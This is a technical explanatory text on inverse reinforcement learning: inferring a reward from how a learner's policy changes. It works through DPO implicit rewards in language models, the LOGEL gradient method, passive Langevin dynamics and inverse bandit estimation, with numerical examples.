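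Scores above 1 are not conclusive evidence that the observer recovered the reward, because imitation can also produce them. PPO learners add random noise to their actions. An observer whose reward is the logarithm of the learner's policy does best by always taking the learner's most likely action, which may well work better than the noisy policy. Jacq and colleagues quote scores of 1.15 on HalfCheetah and 1.12 on Ant for a method that only imitates, although it learned from different experts that were closer to optimal. The gridworld result remains the clearest evidence for the theorem.

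### A learner that stays close to its old policy

Many learners pay a penalty for changing their policy, instead of receiving a bonus for randomness. With a single state, such a learner maximizes

E[r(a)] − β KL(π₂‖π₁),

and the solution is

π₂(a) = π₁(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

Here β is the weight of the penalty, as is usual in this literature. A large β means a small change, whereas a large β in a Boltzmann policy means sharper choices. Taking logarithms gives

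r(a) = β ln(π₂(a)/π₁(a)) + β ln Z,

so the reward is β times the log-ratio of the new policy to the old, plus a constant. If π₁ is uniform, the penalty is the same as an entropy bonus, and the two kinds of learner take the same first step.

The two learners differ from the second step on. With β = 0.5, the bandit learner again goes from a uniform policy to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A soft-improvement learner would stay there, but the bandit learner multiplies its current probabilities by exp(2), exp(1) and exp(0) again and, after normalizing, reaches 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The log-ratios of the two latest policies, times 0.5, still give reward gaps of 0.5. An observer who treated the latest policy alone as a soft improvement would infer gaps of 1, because they would count the first step's preferences again.

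The observer therefore has to know the old policy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) notes that, in general, demonstrations alone cannot separate an unknown old policy from the reward. An agent may choose action A often because A has a high reward or because its old policy already favored A. In experiments with simulated robots, replacing a uniform old policy with a more specific one improved the results on some tasks and worsened them on others.

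### The implicit reward of a language model

Developers often fine-tune language models with a penalty of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, called the *reference model*. The whole fine-tuning run counts as one learning step, from the reference model π₁ to the finished model π₂. The prompt x is the state, and the complete response y is the action.

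Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, inverted this step:

r(x,y) = β ln(π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + β ln Z(x).

In the standard model of human preferences, the probability that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the unknown Z(x) cancels. A developer can then train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without training a separate reward model. The log-ratio times β is now called the model's *implicit reward*.

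An observer who has both models can compute the implicit reward of any response without knowing anything about the training data. This reward is determined only up to a function of the prompt, so the observer can use it to rank two answers to the same question, but not to find out whether the training rewarded answers to one question more than answers to another.

The ambiguity grows when the observer looks inside a response. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each token can count as an action in the state formed by the text so far. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that, for a fixed reference model, each reward on tokens corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function. But the log-ratio gives only the differences between Q-values in the same state. As Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, show for γ = 1,

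r(s,a) = β ln(π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s)) + V(s) − E[V(s′)],

where V(s) is the value of the best policy from state s. The log-ratio is the *advantage* of a token, meaning how much better it is than what the model would do on average at that point. The terms with V are another case of shaping.

When the model writes on its own, each token leads to one definite next state, so the values cancel when the log-ratios are summed. The sum is then the total reward, except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The values no longer cancel if the model is an agent that searches the web or talks to customers, because the environment's replies are partly random. If a customer happens to give an easy answer, V rises by more than expected, and the sum of the log-ratios does not include that extra increase.

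### How well the implicit reward matches the training reward

The formula assumes that training found the best possible policy, which no real training run quite does. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely the formula recovers a reward in practice by fine-tuning a language model with five known reward models in turn and trying to reconstruct each one.

Their observer could sample from the models before and after fine-tuning but didn't use their probabilities. It trained a separate network to pick out the fine-tuned model's response from a set that also included four of the original model's responses to the same prompt. The best score for this task is the log-ratio of a response's probabilities under the fine-tuned and original models, up to a constant for each prompt.

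The reconstructed rewards had an average rank correlation of 0.865 with the true rewards and ordered 85.8% of response pairs the same way. Agreement was better on the responses that matter most for training, with a 91.1% overlap between the top tenths of the two rankings.

Beigi and colleagues also trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. When GPT-4 compared these with the models trained on the true rewards, the new models won 48.0% of the time, where 50% would mean they were equally good. In a further comparison, a model that only imitated the fine-tuned model's responses won 38.5% of the time, while one trained on the reconstructed reward won 48.1%. Unlike in the robot experiments, using the reward clearly improved on imitation alone.

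Oh and colleagues ran a controlled test in which the old policy was known as well. They trained a small language model on two puzzle games, Sokoban, where the model pushes boxes and every move has a definite result, and FrozenLake, where the intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. For each of 64 starting positions, they generated 128 attempts and picked the attempt with the highest average log-ratio. In Sokoban, the picked attempt was successful for every starting position.

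When an earlier version replaced the true reference model, selection was only 4.1 percentage points better than random. This matters in practice because companies seldom release the exact model they started fine-tuning from. In FrozenLake, the choice of reference made little difference. All the versions beat random selection by similar amounts but stayed well below a perfect judge.

### Paraphrases and new subjects

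A reward is most useful if it also applies to responses unlike those in the training data. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared implicit rewards with separate reward models and found that the implicit ones generalized less well to such responses. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated why by training both kinds on the same comparisons, starting from the same language models.

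In one experiment, separate reward models and models with implicit rewards were trained to prefer responses that agree with a statement over responses that disagree. Both ranked every pair of the original responses correctly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit rewards almost always preferred the paraphrased disagreement.

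Razin and colleagues trace this to how each reward changes during training. A separate reward model scores the network's internal representation of a response, which is similar for two sentences with the same meaning. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one lowers others. Training a model to answer "Yes" leaves less probability for "Certainly", so the log-ratio for "Certainly" falls even though people would have liked that answer just as much.

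The implicit reward may therefore describe the new policy accurately and still be a poor guide to the reward that produced it. The model did become less likely to write "Certainly", but an observer would be wrong to infer that the training penalized the word.

With training data from general conversations, implicit rewards usually did worse than separate reward models when the researchers paraphrased or translated the responses, but they did as well or better on new subjects such as mathematics and code.

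An observer who sees a model's probabilities can also recover a reward that its samples would never reveal. Razin and colleagues trained a model to tell whether a path through a network of points visits each point once and returns to the start. Its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs of paths correctly. Training had raised the probability of correct paths relative to incorrect ones, but from such a low level that the model still never generated a correct path.

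Scores for partial responses need extra care. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that one common method trains the log-ratio to predict correctness only on complete responses, but then uses it to score partial ones.

### When training stops early

If training stops before the learner reaches the best policy, the log-ratio gives the reward for which the unfinished policy would have been optimal. How much this reward differs from the training reward depends on how the learner's policy changes during training.

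In the best case, the learner moves toward its goal evenly. Halfway there, its policy is proportional to π₁ exp(r/2β), and the log-ratio gives reward gaps between actions that are half their true size but still puts the actions in the correct order.

Learning by small gradient steps is less even, because a learner rarely tries the actions that its old policy made improbable. Suppose the bandit learner starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475 for A, B and C. Its policy has one adjustable number per action, and it chooses in proportion to the exponentials of these numbers. A gradient step changes each number in proportion to

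π₁(a)(r(a) − r_avg),

where r_avg = 0.2875 is the learner's present average reward. The KL penalty has no effect yet, because the learner has not moved. With a step size of 1, the changes are 0.036 for A, 0.101 for B and −0.137 for C, and the new probabilities are 0.052, 0.530 and 0.418.

With β = 0.5, the log-ratio formula gives A a reward of 0.022, B 0.055 and C −0.064. B now appears to be the best action, although A's true reward is twice as large. With enough further training A would overtake B, but an observer who has only the two models can't tell how far the training got.

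Someone who knows the reward can check whether a policy has finished learning. *VIMPO* (2026) describes how the log-ratios and the reward together imply a value for every point in a response. No reward remains after the response ends, so the implied value there should be 0. An unfinished policy generally fails this test, and *VIMPO* trains models by reducing the gap between that final value and 0. An observer trying to infer the reward can't use the test, because it requires knowing the reward.

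Many fine-tuning methods also leave out the KL penalty and instead limit how far a probability can move in one update. Oh and colleagues prove that a tight limit keeps the new policy close to the old one. But the inversion requires the new policy to be proportional to π₁ exp(r/β), which closeness alone does not ensure. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of near-optimal training can hardly be tested for publicly released models, since developers rarely publish their full training settings and logs.

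## Recovering a reward from gradient steps

When training stops early, the log-ratio formula can rank actions wrongly, as it did for the learner that started with probabilities of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475 for A, B and C. An observer who knows that this learner took a gradient step can correct for the old probabilities by dividing the change in each action's adjustable number by that action's old probability. This gives 0.71 for A, 0.21 for B and −0.29 for C. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.5, as they should be.

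Ramponi and colleagues extended this idea to problems with many states. Their method is LOGEL, short for "Learning Observing a Gradient not-Expert Learner".

### The learner's step

Let θ be the list of a policy's parameters and J(θ) the policy's expected discounted reward. The *gradient* ∇J(θ) gives the rate at which J rises as each parameter increases. LOGEL assumes that the learner moves along it:

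θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + ηₖ∇J(θₖ),

where ηₖ is the learning rate at learning step k. The learner can estimate the gradient from its own runs, because

∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) Σₗ≤ₜ ∇ln π(aₗ|sₗ)].

The vector ∇ln π(aₗ|sₗ) is the direction that makes action aₗ more likely in state sₗ. The formula credits each reward to the actions taken up to that point, so actions that tend to precede high rewards become more likely. Algorithms that learn this way are called *policy-gradient* methods.

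The equation still holds when a gradient step makes the policy worse, which can happen if the learning rate is too high and the step overshoots.

### Solving for the reward

LOGEL also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of q known features,

r(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_qφ_q(s,a).

For a driver, the features might be elapsed time, jerky movement and crashes. The observer knows how to measure them but not how much the driver cares about each.

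With this assumption J is also a weighted sum. It adds up the expected discounted totals of the features, with the same weights. Let Gₖ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the total of feature j changes with parameter i. Then ∇J(θₖ) = Gₖw, and the learner's change of parameters dₖ = θₖ₊₁ − θₖ satisfies

dₖ = ηₖGₖw.

Everything here except w is observable or computable if the observer knows the parameters, the learning rates and the tables Gₖ. With estimated quantities the equations will not hold exactly, so LOGEL picks the weights with the smallest total squared error,

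Σₖ ‖dₖ − ηₖGₖw‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(Σₖ ηₖ²GₖᵀGₖ) w = Σₖ ηₖGₖᵀdₖ.

This has a single solution if the matrix on the left has full rank and is therefore invertible. The condition fails when some combination of features has an expected total that does not change with small changes in the parameters at any of the observed policies. Adding that combination to the reward would then leave all of the learner's steps unchanged.

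Reward shaping is such a combination, because it adds the same amount to every policy's expected total reward. If the features can express a shaping term, the condition fails no matter how many steps the observer sees. LOGEL recovers a single reward if they can't and the condition holds. In that case, the choice of features has removed the ambiguity that remained after an exact step of soft policy improvement. This result depends on the assumption that the true reward is a sum of those features.

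When the matrix is singular or nearly so, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty λ‖w‖² to the squared error. This makes the solution unique, but the penalty partly determines what it is.

### The two small examples again

Suppose a learner faces the bandit with mean rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. It has one parameter per action and uses a *softmax* policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The gradient for each action is again π(a)(r(a) − r_avg). At the uniform policy r_avg is 0.5, so the gradient is (0.167, 0, −0.167). With a learning rate of 0.6, the parameters move by (0.1, 0, −0.1).

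The observer divides by 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and gets (0.5, 0, −0.5). These are the rewards minus their average, so the gaps of 0.5 are correct. The average stays unknown because raising all three rewards equally doesn't change the gradient. With one feature per action, LOGEL therefore has one more weight than the gradients can determine. The observer can set C's reward to 0 and solve for the other two, or use a very small penalty, which selects (0.5, 0, −0.5).

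If the observer doesn't know the learning rate, it can't determine the scale either. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with a learning rate of 0.3 give the same step.

The division also magnifies measurement errors. Suppose the learner has reached probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the observer's measurement of each parameter change is off by 0.001. The resulting error in the reward is 0.001/(0.6 × 0.90) = 0.002 for A, but 0.001/(0.6 × 0.01) = 0.17 for C, a third of the gap between the rewards of B and C. A gradient learner hardly adjusts the parameters of actions it rarely takes, so its steps contain little information about those actions' rewards.

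With more states, one division is no longer enough to recover the reward. In the earlier example, a hiker with γ = 0.9 chooses between stopping at a shelter (reward 0.5) and going on to a fork that leads to a hut (reward 1) or a dead end (reward 0). Here the hiker has one parameter for going on and one for taking the hut path, and starts by choosing at random in both places.

Under the random policy, going on is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the shelter's 0.5. The probability of going on changes with its parameter at a rate of 0.25, so the gradient for going on is 0.25 × (0.45 − 0.5) = −0.0125. The gradient for the hut path is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.1125. After this step the hiker is slightly more likely to stop at the shelter, even though the hut route is worth 0.9. Someone who judged the hiker's tastes by the direction of change would conclude that the hiker prefers the shelter.

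LOGEL gets this right. If the observer knows the learning rate and assumes the dead end's reward is 0, the change at the fork implies that the hut's reward is 1. Substituting this into the equation for going on gives 0.5 for the shelter. Without the assumption about the dead end, the observer could add 0.9 to the shelter's reward and 1 to the reward at each end of the fork. Every route's discounted total would rise by 0.9, so the hiker's steps would stay the same.

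### Working from trajectories

An observer who sees only trajectories has to estimate the tables Gₖ, the policy parameters and the learning rates. The observer can estimate Gₖ without seeing the reward, in the same way a learner estimates its gradient but with each feature in turn replacing the reward.

LOGEL estimates the parameters by *behavioral cloning*, which fits a policy to each batch by maximum likelihood, as LfL does. Fitting the parameters, rates and weights together would use the data better, but Ramponi and colleagues rule it out as impractical because, with m learning steps, it requires derivatives of the expected reward up to order m.

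LOGEL then alternates between two calculations. With the learning rates held fixed, it solves for the weights as before. With the weights fixed, it sets each learning rate to the value that best fits that step,

ηₖ = (gₖ·dₖ)/(gₖ·gₖ), where gₖ = Gₖw,

or to a small positive minimum if this value is lower. The minimum matters, because without it the observer could explain every step equally well by reversing the sign of the reward and of all the learning rates. The scale is still open, since doubling the weights and halving the rates changes nothing.

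Small steps are hard to detect from sampled choices. In the bandit example, the step from the uniform policy changes the probabilities only to 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301. If the observer estimates both policies from 1,000 choices each, the typical error in the recovered gap between A and B is about 0.55, which is larger than the gap. Reducing the error to 0.055 takes 100,000 choices per policy.

Behavioral cloning also requires a guess about how the learner's policy is built, because that affects the gradient step. Suppose the learner with probabilities of 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475 doubles B's parameter before taking the exponential. This doubles the gradient for that parameter, and the resulting change is doubled again when the policy is computed, so B's shift is four times that of an ordinary softmax learner. An observer who assumes an ordinary softmax gets 0.85 for B and 0.71 for A, and concludes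 that B is the better action.

### How the error depends on the data

When the observer knows the parameters and learning rates but estimates the gradients from n trajectories per policy, Ramponi and colleagues prove that with high probability the error in the weights is at most a constant times

(M/λ) √(dq ln(2/δ)/2n) (√(ln(dq)/m) + √(dq)).

Here d is the number of policy parameters, q the number of features, m the number of learning steps and M a limit on the size of the gradients. Now λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix the observer inverts, and it is small when the steps barely distinguish some features from others. The probability that the bound fails depends on δ.

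Only the first term in the last bracket shrinks with more learning steps. Ignoring constants, with five parameters and five features, the bracket is 6.8 for one step and 5.6 for ten, and it never falls below 5. Quadrupling the number of trajectories per policy halves the whole bound.

The second term comes from noise in the estimated gradients, which are the explanatory variables of the regression. Noise in an explanatory variable pulls its weight toward zero. Unlike noise in the outcome, this error doesn't average out over more steps, so the observer only becomes more confident in the wrong weights. Suppose a feature's true gradient is 1 and the observer's estimates of it have a variance of 0.25. The recovered weight settles at 1²/(1² + 0.25) = 0.8 of the true weight. For a feature with a true gradient of 0.5 and the same noise, it settles at 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25) = 0.5 of the true weight.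 If the learner cares equally about both features, the observer concludes that it cares 1.6 times as much about the first.

In practice the problem may be milder, because learners estimate their gradients too. If the observer has the runs that the learner learned from, the same noise appears in both the learner's step and the observer's estimate, and this shared noise cancels.

### Tests of LOGEL

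Ramponi and colleagues first tested LOGEL on a gridworld with five areas, whose rewards were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. The observer knew the learner's policy parameters and had one feature per area. With enough trajectories, it recovered the weights from a single learning step. With only five trajectories of 20 moves per policy, it needed several steps, and the error kept falling as the number of steps rose from two to ten. The part of the bound that remains even with more steps had no visible effect.

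The researchers scaled both sets of weights to a common length before comparing them, so the comparison tests the proportions between rewards. Since the five areas make up the whole grid, adding the same number to all five weights would in principle change no gradient, as in the bandit.

They then tested LOGEL on two of the simulated robots from the LfL tests, Reacher and Hopper. The learner again used PPO, which does not follow the plain gradient. The observer saw learning steps 10 to 20, because the earlier ones were too noisy. LOGEL found a good reward for both robots, although training on it was slow for Reacher. LfL failed on Hopper in the same rerun. LOGEL also did well on gridworld learners that don't follow gradients.

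This comparison doesn't isolate the learning rule, because the two methods searched very different sets of rewards. For Hopper, LOGEL used two hand-chosen features, the distance covered since the previous moment and the squared size of the action. Only the ratio of the two weights affects behavior, so the observer had to infer little more than one number and the right signs. For Reacher, LOGEL used a set of functions of the distance to the target, plus the squared size of the action. LfL had to fit a neural network without hand-chosen features. A network can also reward lying on the ground, while LOGEL's two Hopper features have no term for it.

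A preliminary driving test shows that the inferred reward weights can be far off even when the reward is broadly right. Ramponi and colleagues observed ten updates of a simulated driver learning to enter a priority road. The driver followed a set of rules, which the observer approximated with a simple linear policy.

| Feature | Recovered weight | True weight |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 0.0401 | 0.0017 |
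| Jerk | 0.0174 | 0.0003 |
| Harsh slowing | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Crash | 0.9424 | 0.9980 |

The researchers describe the two sets of weights as quite similar, and the observer correctly found that crashes matter far more than anything else. But relative to a crash, it overestimated the importance of time by a factor of 25 and of jerk by a factor of about 60. Someone who used the inferred weights to predict how much crash risk the driver would accept to save a minute would get far too high an answer.

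### Policies that change while they are watched

LOGEL needs a batch of trajectories from each policy. Sivakumar and colleagues study a learner that may change its policy after every trajectory, so they fit one policy to each bundle of B successive trajectories. They assume that the learning rate is known and is small enough that neighboring policies are nearly the same.

Suppose the probability of any set of actions changes by at most ε from one policy to the next. For trajectories of T moves, Sivakumar and colleagues bound the expected squared error of the estimate by

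4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²,

where |Π| is the number of policies under consideration. The middle term is the sampling error, which a larger bundle reduces. The other two grow with the bundle, because later policies differ from the first and also lead the learner to different states. Some bundle size minimizes the sum, and if ε is small enough the result beats the corresponding bound for a single trajectory.

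The guarantee is weak in the researchers' own experiment, where γ = 0.999 and B = 15. The first term is then about 56,000ε. The squared error cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.00002. With ε that small, a policy could shift by at most 0.09 in total over the experiment's 5,000 trajectories, much less than a learner needs to get from random moves to a good route. The choice of B = 15 therefore rests on trial and error. They found that larger bundles made the fitted policies change faster from one bundle to the next.

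Once it has the fitted policies, the observer trains a neural network to output rewards that would explain the changes between them, so it needs no list of features. Very different network parameters can produce the same policy, so the parameters of two fitted policies may differ for reasons unrelated to learning. Sivakumar and colleagues therefore start each fit from the previous one and use only the last layer of parameters.

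They tested this on a 7×7 grid with a reward of 20 at the goal and penalties of 2 to 5 elsewhere. An agent trained on the recovered reward earned 57.8 on average, against 57.5 for the original learner. The observer used a network of the same shape as the learner's, with 16 hidden units. The result was just as good with 8 or 24 units, but fell to 46.9 with 32. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from just the first 750 trajectories. Its estimate was least certain for squares that the learner seldom visited, such as the bottom left corner.

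The update rule in this work credits each action only with the next reward, while the usual rule also credits it with all later rewards. If an observer applied the method unchanged to a learner that uses the usual rule, the network would tend to learn the total reward to expect from a square onward instead of the reward for the square itself.

### Reconstructing the expected reward without features

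*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2020) also does without features, but its observer reconstructs J(θ), the expected reward of a policy as a function of its parameters. The observer watches many learners that have the same reward, start from random parameters and follow noisy gradients.

The method builds on *Langevin dynamics*, in which a point x moves uphill on J while random noise pushes it around:

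xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + μ(β/2)∇J(xₖ) + √μ nₖ.

Here μ is a small step size, nₖ is standard normal noise and β sets the strength of the uphill pull. In the long run, the point visits each region in proportion to exp(βJ(x)), so taking the logarithm of how often it visits a region and dividing by β gives J up to an additive constant. If β = 1 and the point spends 2.7 times as long near one set of parameters as near another, J is higher near the first by ln 2.7 ≈ 1.

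The observer can't run this directly, because it needs the gradient at its own point xₖ and sees only the learner's step at θₖ. If it could request gradients at points of its choosing, ordinary Langevin dynamics would be enough, as *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) points out. The *passive* version makes do with the gradients that happen to arrive. In its simplest form the observer uses

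xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + Kₕ(θₖ − xₖ)(θₖ₊₁ − θₖ)/(2ρ(xₖ)) + √μ nₖ.

The *kernel* Kₕ is a bell-shaped function of width h that gives a large weight to a learner's step taken close to xₖ and almost none to one taken far away. The learners draw their starting parameters from the density ρ, which the observer has to know. More learners pass through regions where ρ is high, so dividing by ρ keeps their steps from counting too much. Krishnamurthy and Yin's main version instead rescales the observer's steps and noise by ρ, and leads to the same long-run distribution.

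The observer's β equals the learner's learning rate divided by μ. An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can again recover J only up to scale.

The proof assumes that the parameters at which the learners take their steps are drawn from ρ, which is plausible if the runs are short and new learners keep starting. Learners that ran to completion would cluster near the best policies, so few of their gradients would come from elsewhere.

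In a test with two parameters, 100,000 learners took 100 steps each, and J had two separate peaks. The distribution of the observer's point over the parameter space almost exactly matched that of ordinary Langevin dynamics. Compared one parameter at a time, the two distributions differed by 0.012 and 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ten million steps is a lot of data for two parameters, and the number needed grows quickly with more parameters. If the learners start from a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, about 2% of them start within 0.2 of its center. In 124 dimensions practically none do, so the kernel is almost always close to zero and the learners' steps have little effect on the observer's point. To fix this, Krishnamurthy and Yin collect a pool of steps before each move and average them, with weights that depend on distance and add up to one. The nearest steps then count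 even if they are far away, and the observer no longer needs to know ρ.

With pools of 100, this version gave a good approximation on a classification problem with 124 parameters. It did about as well as an observer that could ask for gradients near its own point. An observer that used the learners' gradients without any kernel did very poorly.

J has an advantage over a table of rewards because shaping adds only a constant to J. But J measures how good each policy is in the environment where the learners trained, and the observer cannot tell from it which states or actions are rewarded. If a landslide closed one of the hiker's paths, the observer would need J for the new terrain and could not get it from the old J.

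### A reward that jumps

The observer's step size μ is constant, so its estimate keeps updating and can track a changing reward. Krishnamurthy and Yin analyzed a reward that jumps at random among a fixed set of possibilities, without the learners or the observer knowing when. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, restates the analysis with an adversary's radar in mind. The radar adapts its sensing as it learns, and an observer cannot realistically choose the points where the radar evaluates its gradients.

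The outcome depends on how often the reward jumps relative to how fast the observer moves. If jumps are rare by comparison, the observer in effect faces a constant reward and samples from the distribution that matches it. If the two speeds are similar, the observer follows the current reward and is pulled in a new direction after each jump. In that case, the theorem describes how the observer moves but doesn't give a single function that could be recovered from where it goes over the long run.

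If the reward jumps much faster than the observer's estimate moves, the observer recovers an average of the possible rewards, weighted by how much of the time each one applies. Suppose the film user's rewards for thrillers, comedies and westerns alternate quickly between (1, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 1), spending half the time at each. The average is 0.5 for all three genres, so the observer would conclude that the user is indifferent between them, even though the user always has a favorite.

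## Recovering rewards from the exploration of a bandit learner

The film service has only a single stream of T choices, not batches of trajectories from which to estimate a policy or a gradient. Guo and colleagues define the *inverse bandit problem* as estimating every arm's mean reward from such a stream without seeing any payoffs.

Adding a constant to every arm's mean doesn't change the learner's choices, so the observer either knows the best arm's mean in advance, though not which arm it is, or estimates only the suboptimality gaps. Ranking the arms is easy because a good learner pulls better arms more often, but it is hard to tell how large the gaps are, for example whether the user likes comedies nearly as much as thrillers or much less.

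### A limit set by the number of pulls

Let n be the number of times the learner can be expected to pull a certain suboptimal arm. Guo and colleagues consider payoffs of 0 or 1, with means between 0.25 and 0.75. For any such bandit, they construct a near-copy that differs only in the mean of that arm. They prove that on at least one of the two bandits, every method of estimating the arm's mean has an expected error of at least

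(1/16) · min(1/√n, 1).

The proof compares what the learner experiences in the two bandits. Suppose arm B gives a reward half the time in the original and 52% of the time in the copy. Only B's rewards can make the learner behave differently. After 100 pulls, B's average reward typically differs from its true mean by 0.05, which is more than the 0.02 difference between the bandits, so the learner and anyone watching its choices can hardly tell them apart. The same limit would apply if the observer also saw the rewards.

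For 100 pulls, the formula gives a minimum error of only 0.006, and real errors are larger. How the limit depends on n matters more, because a learner that keeps its regret low by rarely pulling bad arms also reveals little about them. With two arms, the achievable error is roughly proportional to √(Δ/regret), so halving the error requires four times the regret.

### Reading gaps from an optimistic learner

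The bound holds for every learner, but reaching it requires knowing how the learner explores. Guo and colleagues study two standard algorithms. One is the *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithm, which gives every arm a score equal to its average payoff so far plus a width

C = √(2 ln T / n),

where n now counts the actual pulls of the arm up to that point. The learner always pulls the arm with the highest score. An arm it has seldom tried has a large width, so the learner returns to it now and then in case its average was bad luck.

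The observer can't see the averages, but it can compute the widths, which depend only on T and the counts. When the learner pulls a bad arm for the last time, that arm has the highest score. Soon afterwards the best arm has the highest score again. A single pull changes the scores only a little, so at that point they must have been about equal:

average of bad arm + C of bad arm ≈ average of best arm + C of best arm.

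The difference between the averages is therefore about equal to the difference between the widths, which the observer knows.

Suppose a learner plays two arms for 10,000 rounds and pulls the bad one 100 times. The bad arm's width is √(18.42/100) = 0.43, and the best arm's width, after 9,900 pulls, is 0.04. The estimated gap is 0.43 − 0.04 = 0.39. Strictly, the procedure uses the counts at the time of the bad arm's last pull. If that pull came in round 8,000, the estimate would be 0.38.

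Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, arrive at the same relation from a different direction. They wanted to know when statisticians can treat data from a UCB learner like ordinary independent samples. They prove that as T grows, the number of pulls of each arm settles close to a fixed value, which satisfies

√(2 ln T / n) = √(2 ln T / n of best arm) + Δ.

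For the bandit with mean rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula predicts about 62 pulls of B and 17 of C in 10,000 rounds, and 108 and 27 in a million. If the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of pulls, a record a hundred times as long reduces the error in the estimate for B by only about a quarter.

### Learners that eliminate arms

The other algorithm is *successive elimination*. The learner pulls all the remaining arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average is at least 2C below the highest. Because the learner has pulled the remaining arms equally often, they all have the same width. The observer estimates an arm's gap as twice the width at the time the learner last pulled it.

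If this learner dropped an arm after 100 pulls out of 10,000 rounds, the estimated gap would be 2 × 0.43 = 0.86, compared with 0.39 for a UCB learner that pulled the arm 100 times. The eliminating learner needs about 490 pulls to rule out an arm with a gap of 0.39. The extra pulls increase its regret but give the observer a more accurate estimate.

For both algorithms, Guo and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most a constant times

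√(ln(n√K) / n),

where K is the number of arms and n is again the expected number of pulls. Apart from the constant and the logarithm, this matches the lower bound. An observer who saw all the payoffs could average them and get an error of about 1/√n, so hiding the payoffs costs surprisingly little if the observer knows the algorithm.

The guarantee also requires a run long enough for the best arm to stand out. With two arms and the usual widths, T must be at least 64 ln T/Δ², which is about 3,400 rounds for a gap of 0.39 and about 72,000 for a gap of 0.1. When the gap is small, though, the learner pulls the nearly-best arm many times, which gives an accurate estimate.

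### Simulations, batteries and genes

To vary how much the learner explores, Guo and colleagues replace ln T in the interval width with (Tᵅ − 1)/α. This expression approaches ln T as α approaches 0, and a larger α means wider intervals and more exploration. At T = 5,000, a learner with α = 0.25 pulls bad arms about 3.5 times as often as one using the standard rule.

The simulations used two arms with means of 1 and 0.5 and ran for 500 to 5,000 rounds. Estimates improved with longer runs and were better for α = 0.25 than for α = 0.15. When plotted against the learner's regret instead of time, the mean squared errors for the two settings fell on nearly the same line. Doubling the regret roughly halved the squared error, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the worst arm was the hardest to estimate because the learner pulled it least.

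Engineers looking for the charging protocol that makes a battery last longest often use a bandit algorithm to decide which protocol to test next. To learn later how good the other protocols were, someone could repeat the tests, which is expensive, or try to infer the answer from the order of the original tests. Guo and colleagues tested this inference using battery lifetimes fitted to a mix of laboratory data and physical simulations, with a UCB learner choosing among 20 protocols. The estimates improved for every protocol as the run grew longer.

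They also compared two temperature ranges. Expected lifetimes ran from 573 to 1,208 cycles at high temperatures, but only from 901 to 962 at low temperatures. A protocol that did about equally well in both ranges was easier to estimate at low temperatures, where it was closer to the best protocol and the learner tested it more often.

The gene data come from an experiment on how fruit fly genes affect the replication of influenza virus. The learner looked for the most important genes among 100, 200 or 400 candidates, and the observer estimated the effect of one gene. The number of candidates made little difference to the error.

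In all these tests, the learner was a program that followed exactly the algorithm the observer assumed. The battery and gene data make the rewards realistic, but they provide no evidence that a human experimenter explores this way.

### Exploration that says nothing about the gaps

A learner can explore a lot without revealing any gaps. An *explore-then-commit* learner chooses at random for a fixed number of rounds, on the order of T^(2/3), and then stays with whichever arm has the best average. For T = 10,000, that could be 464 rounds, or about 155 pulls of each of three arms. If the arms have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, the regret is about 232, or 0.023 per round. The regret per round shrinks toward zero in longer runs, so this is a no-regret learner.

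If B's mean drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the learner still spends 464 rounds choosing at random and then almost certainly commits to A, so the observer sees the same kind of record as before. A UCB learner would cut its pulls of B from about 62 to 21. Guo and colleagues conclude that the observer can estimate gaps only if the learner's exploration depends on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an observer who knows only that a learner is no-regret can't learn more than which action is best.

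Knowing that the learner adapts its exploration to the gaps is still not enough. Many good algorithms pull a bad arm about ln T/Δ² times, up to a constant factor. This suggests the estimate

Δ ≈ C₀ √(ln T / n),

which doesn't seem to require knowing the algorithm. The difficulty is choosing C₀. Guo and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 0.75, 1 and 1.5 in simulations. For a bad arm with 100 pulls in 10,000 rounds, these would give gaps of 0.06, 0.23, 0.30 and 0.46. A longer record doesn't help, because a wrong constant stays wrong however large T becomes.

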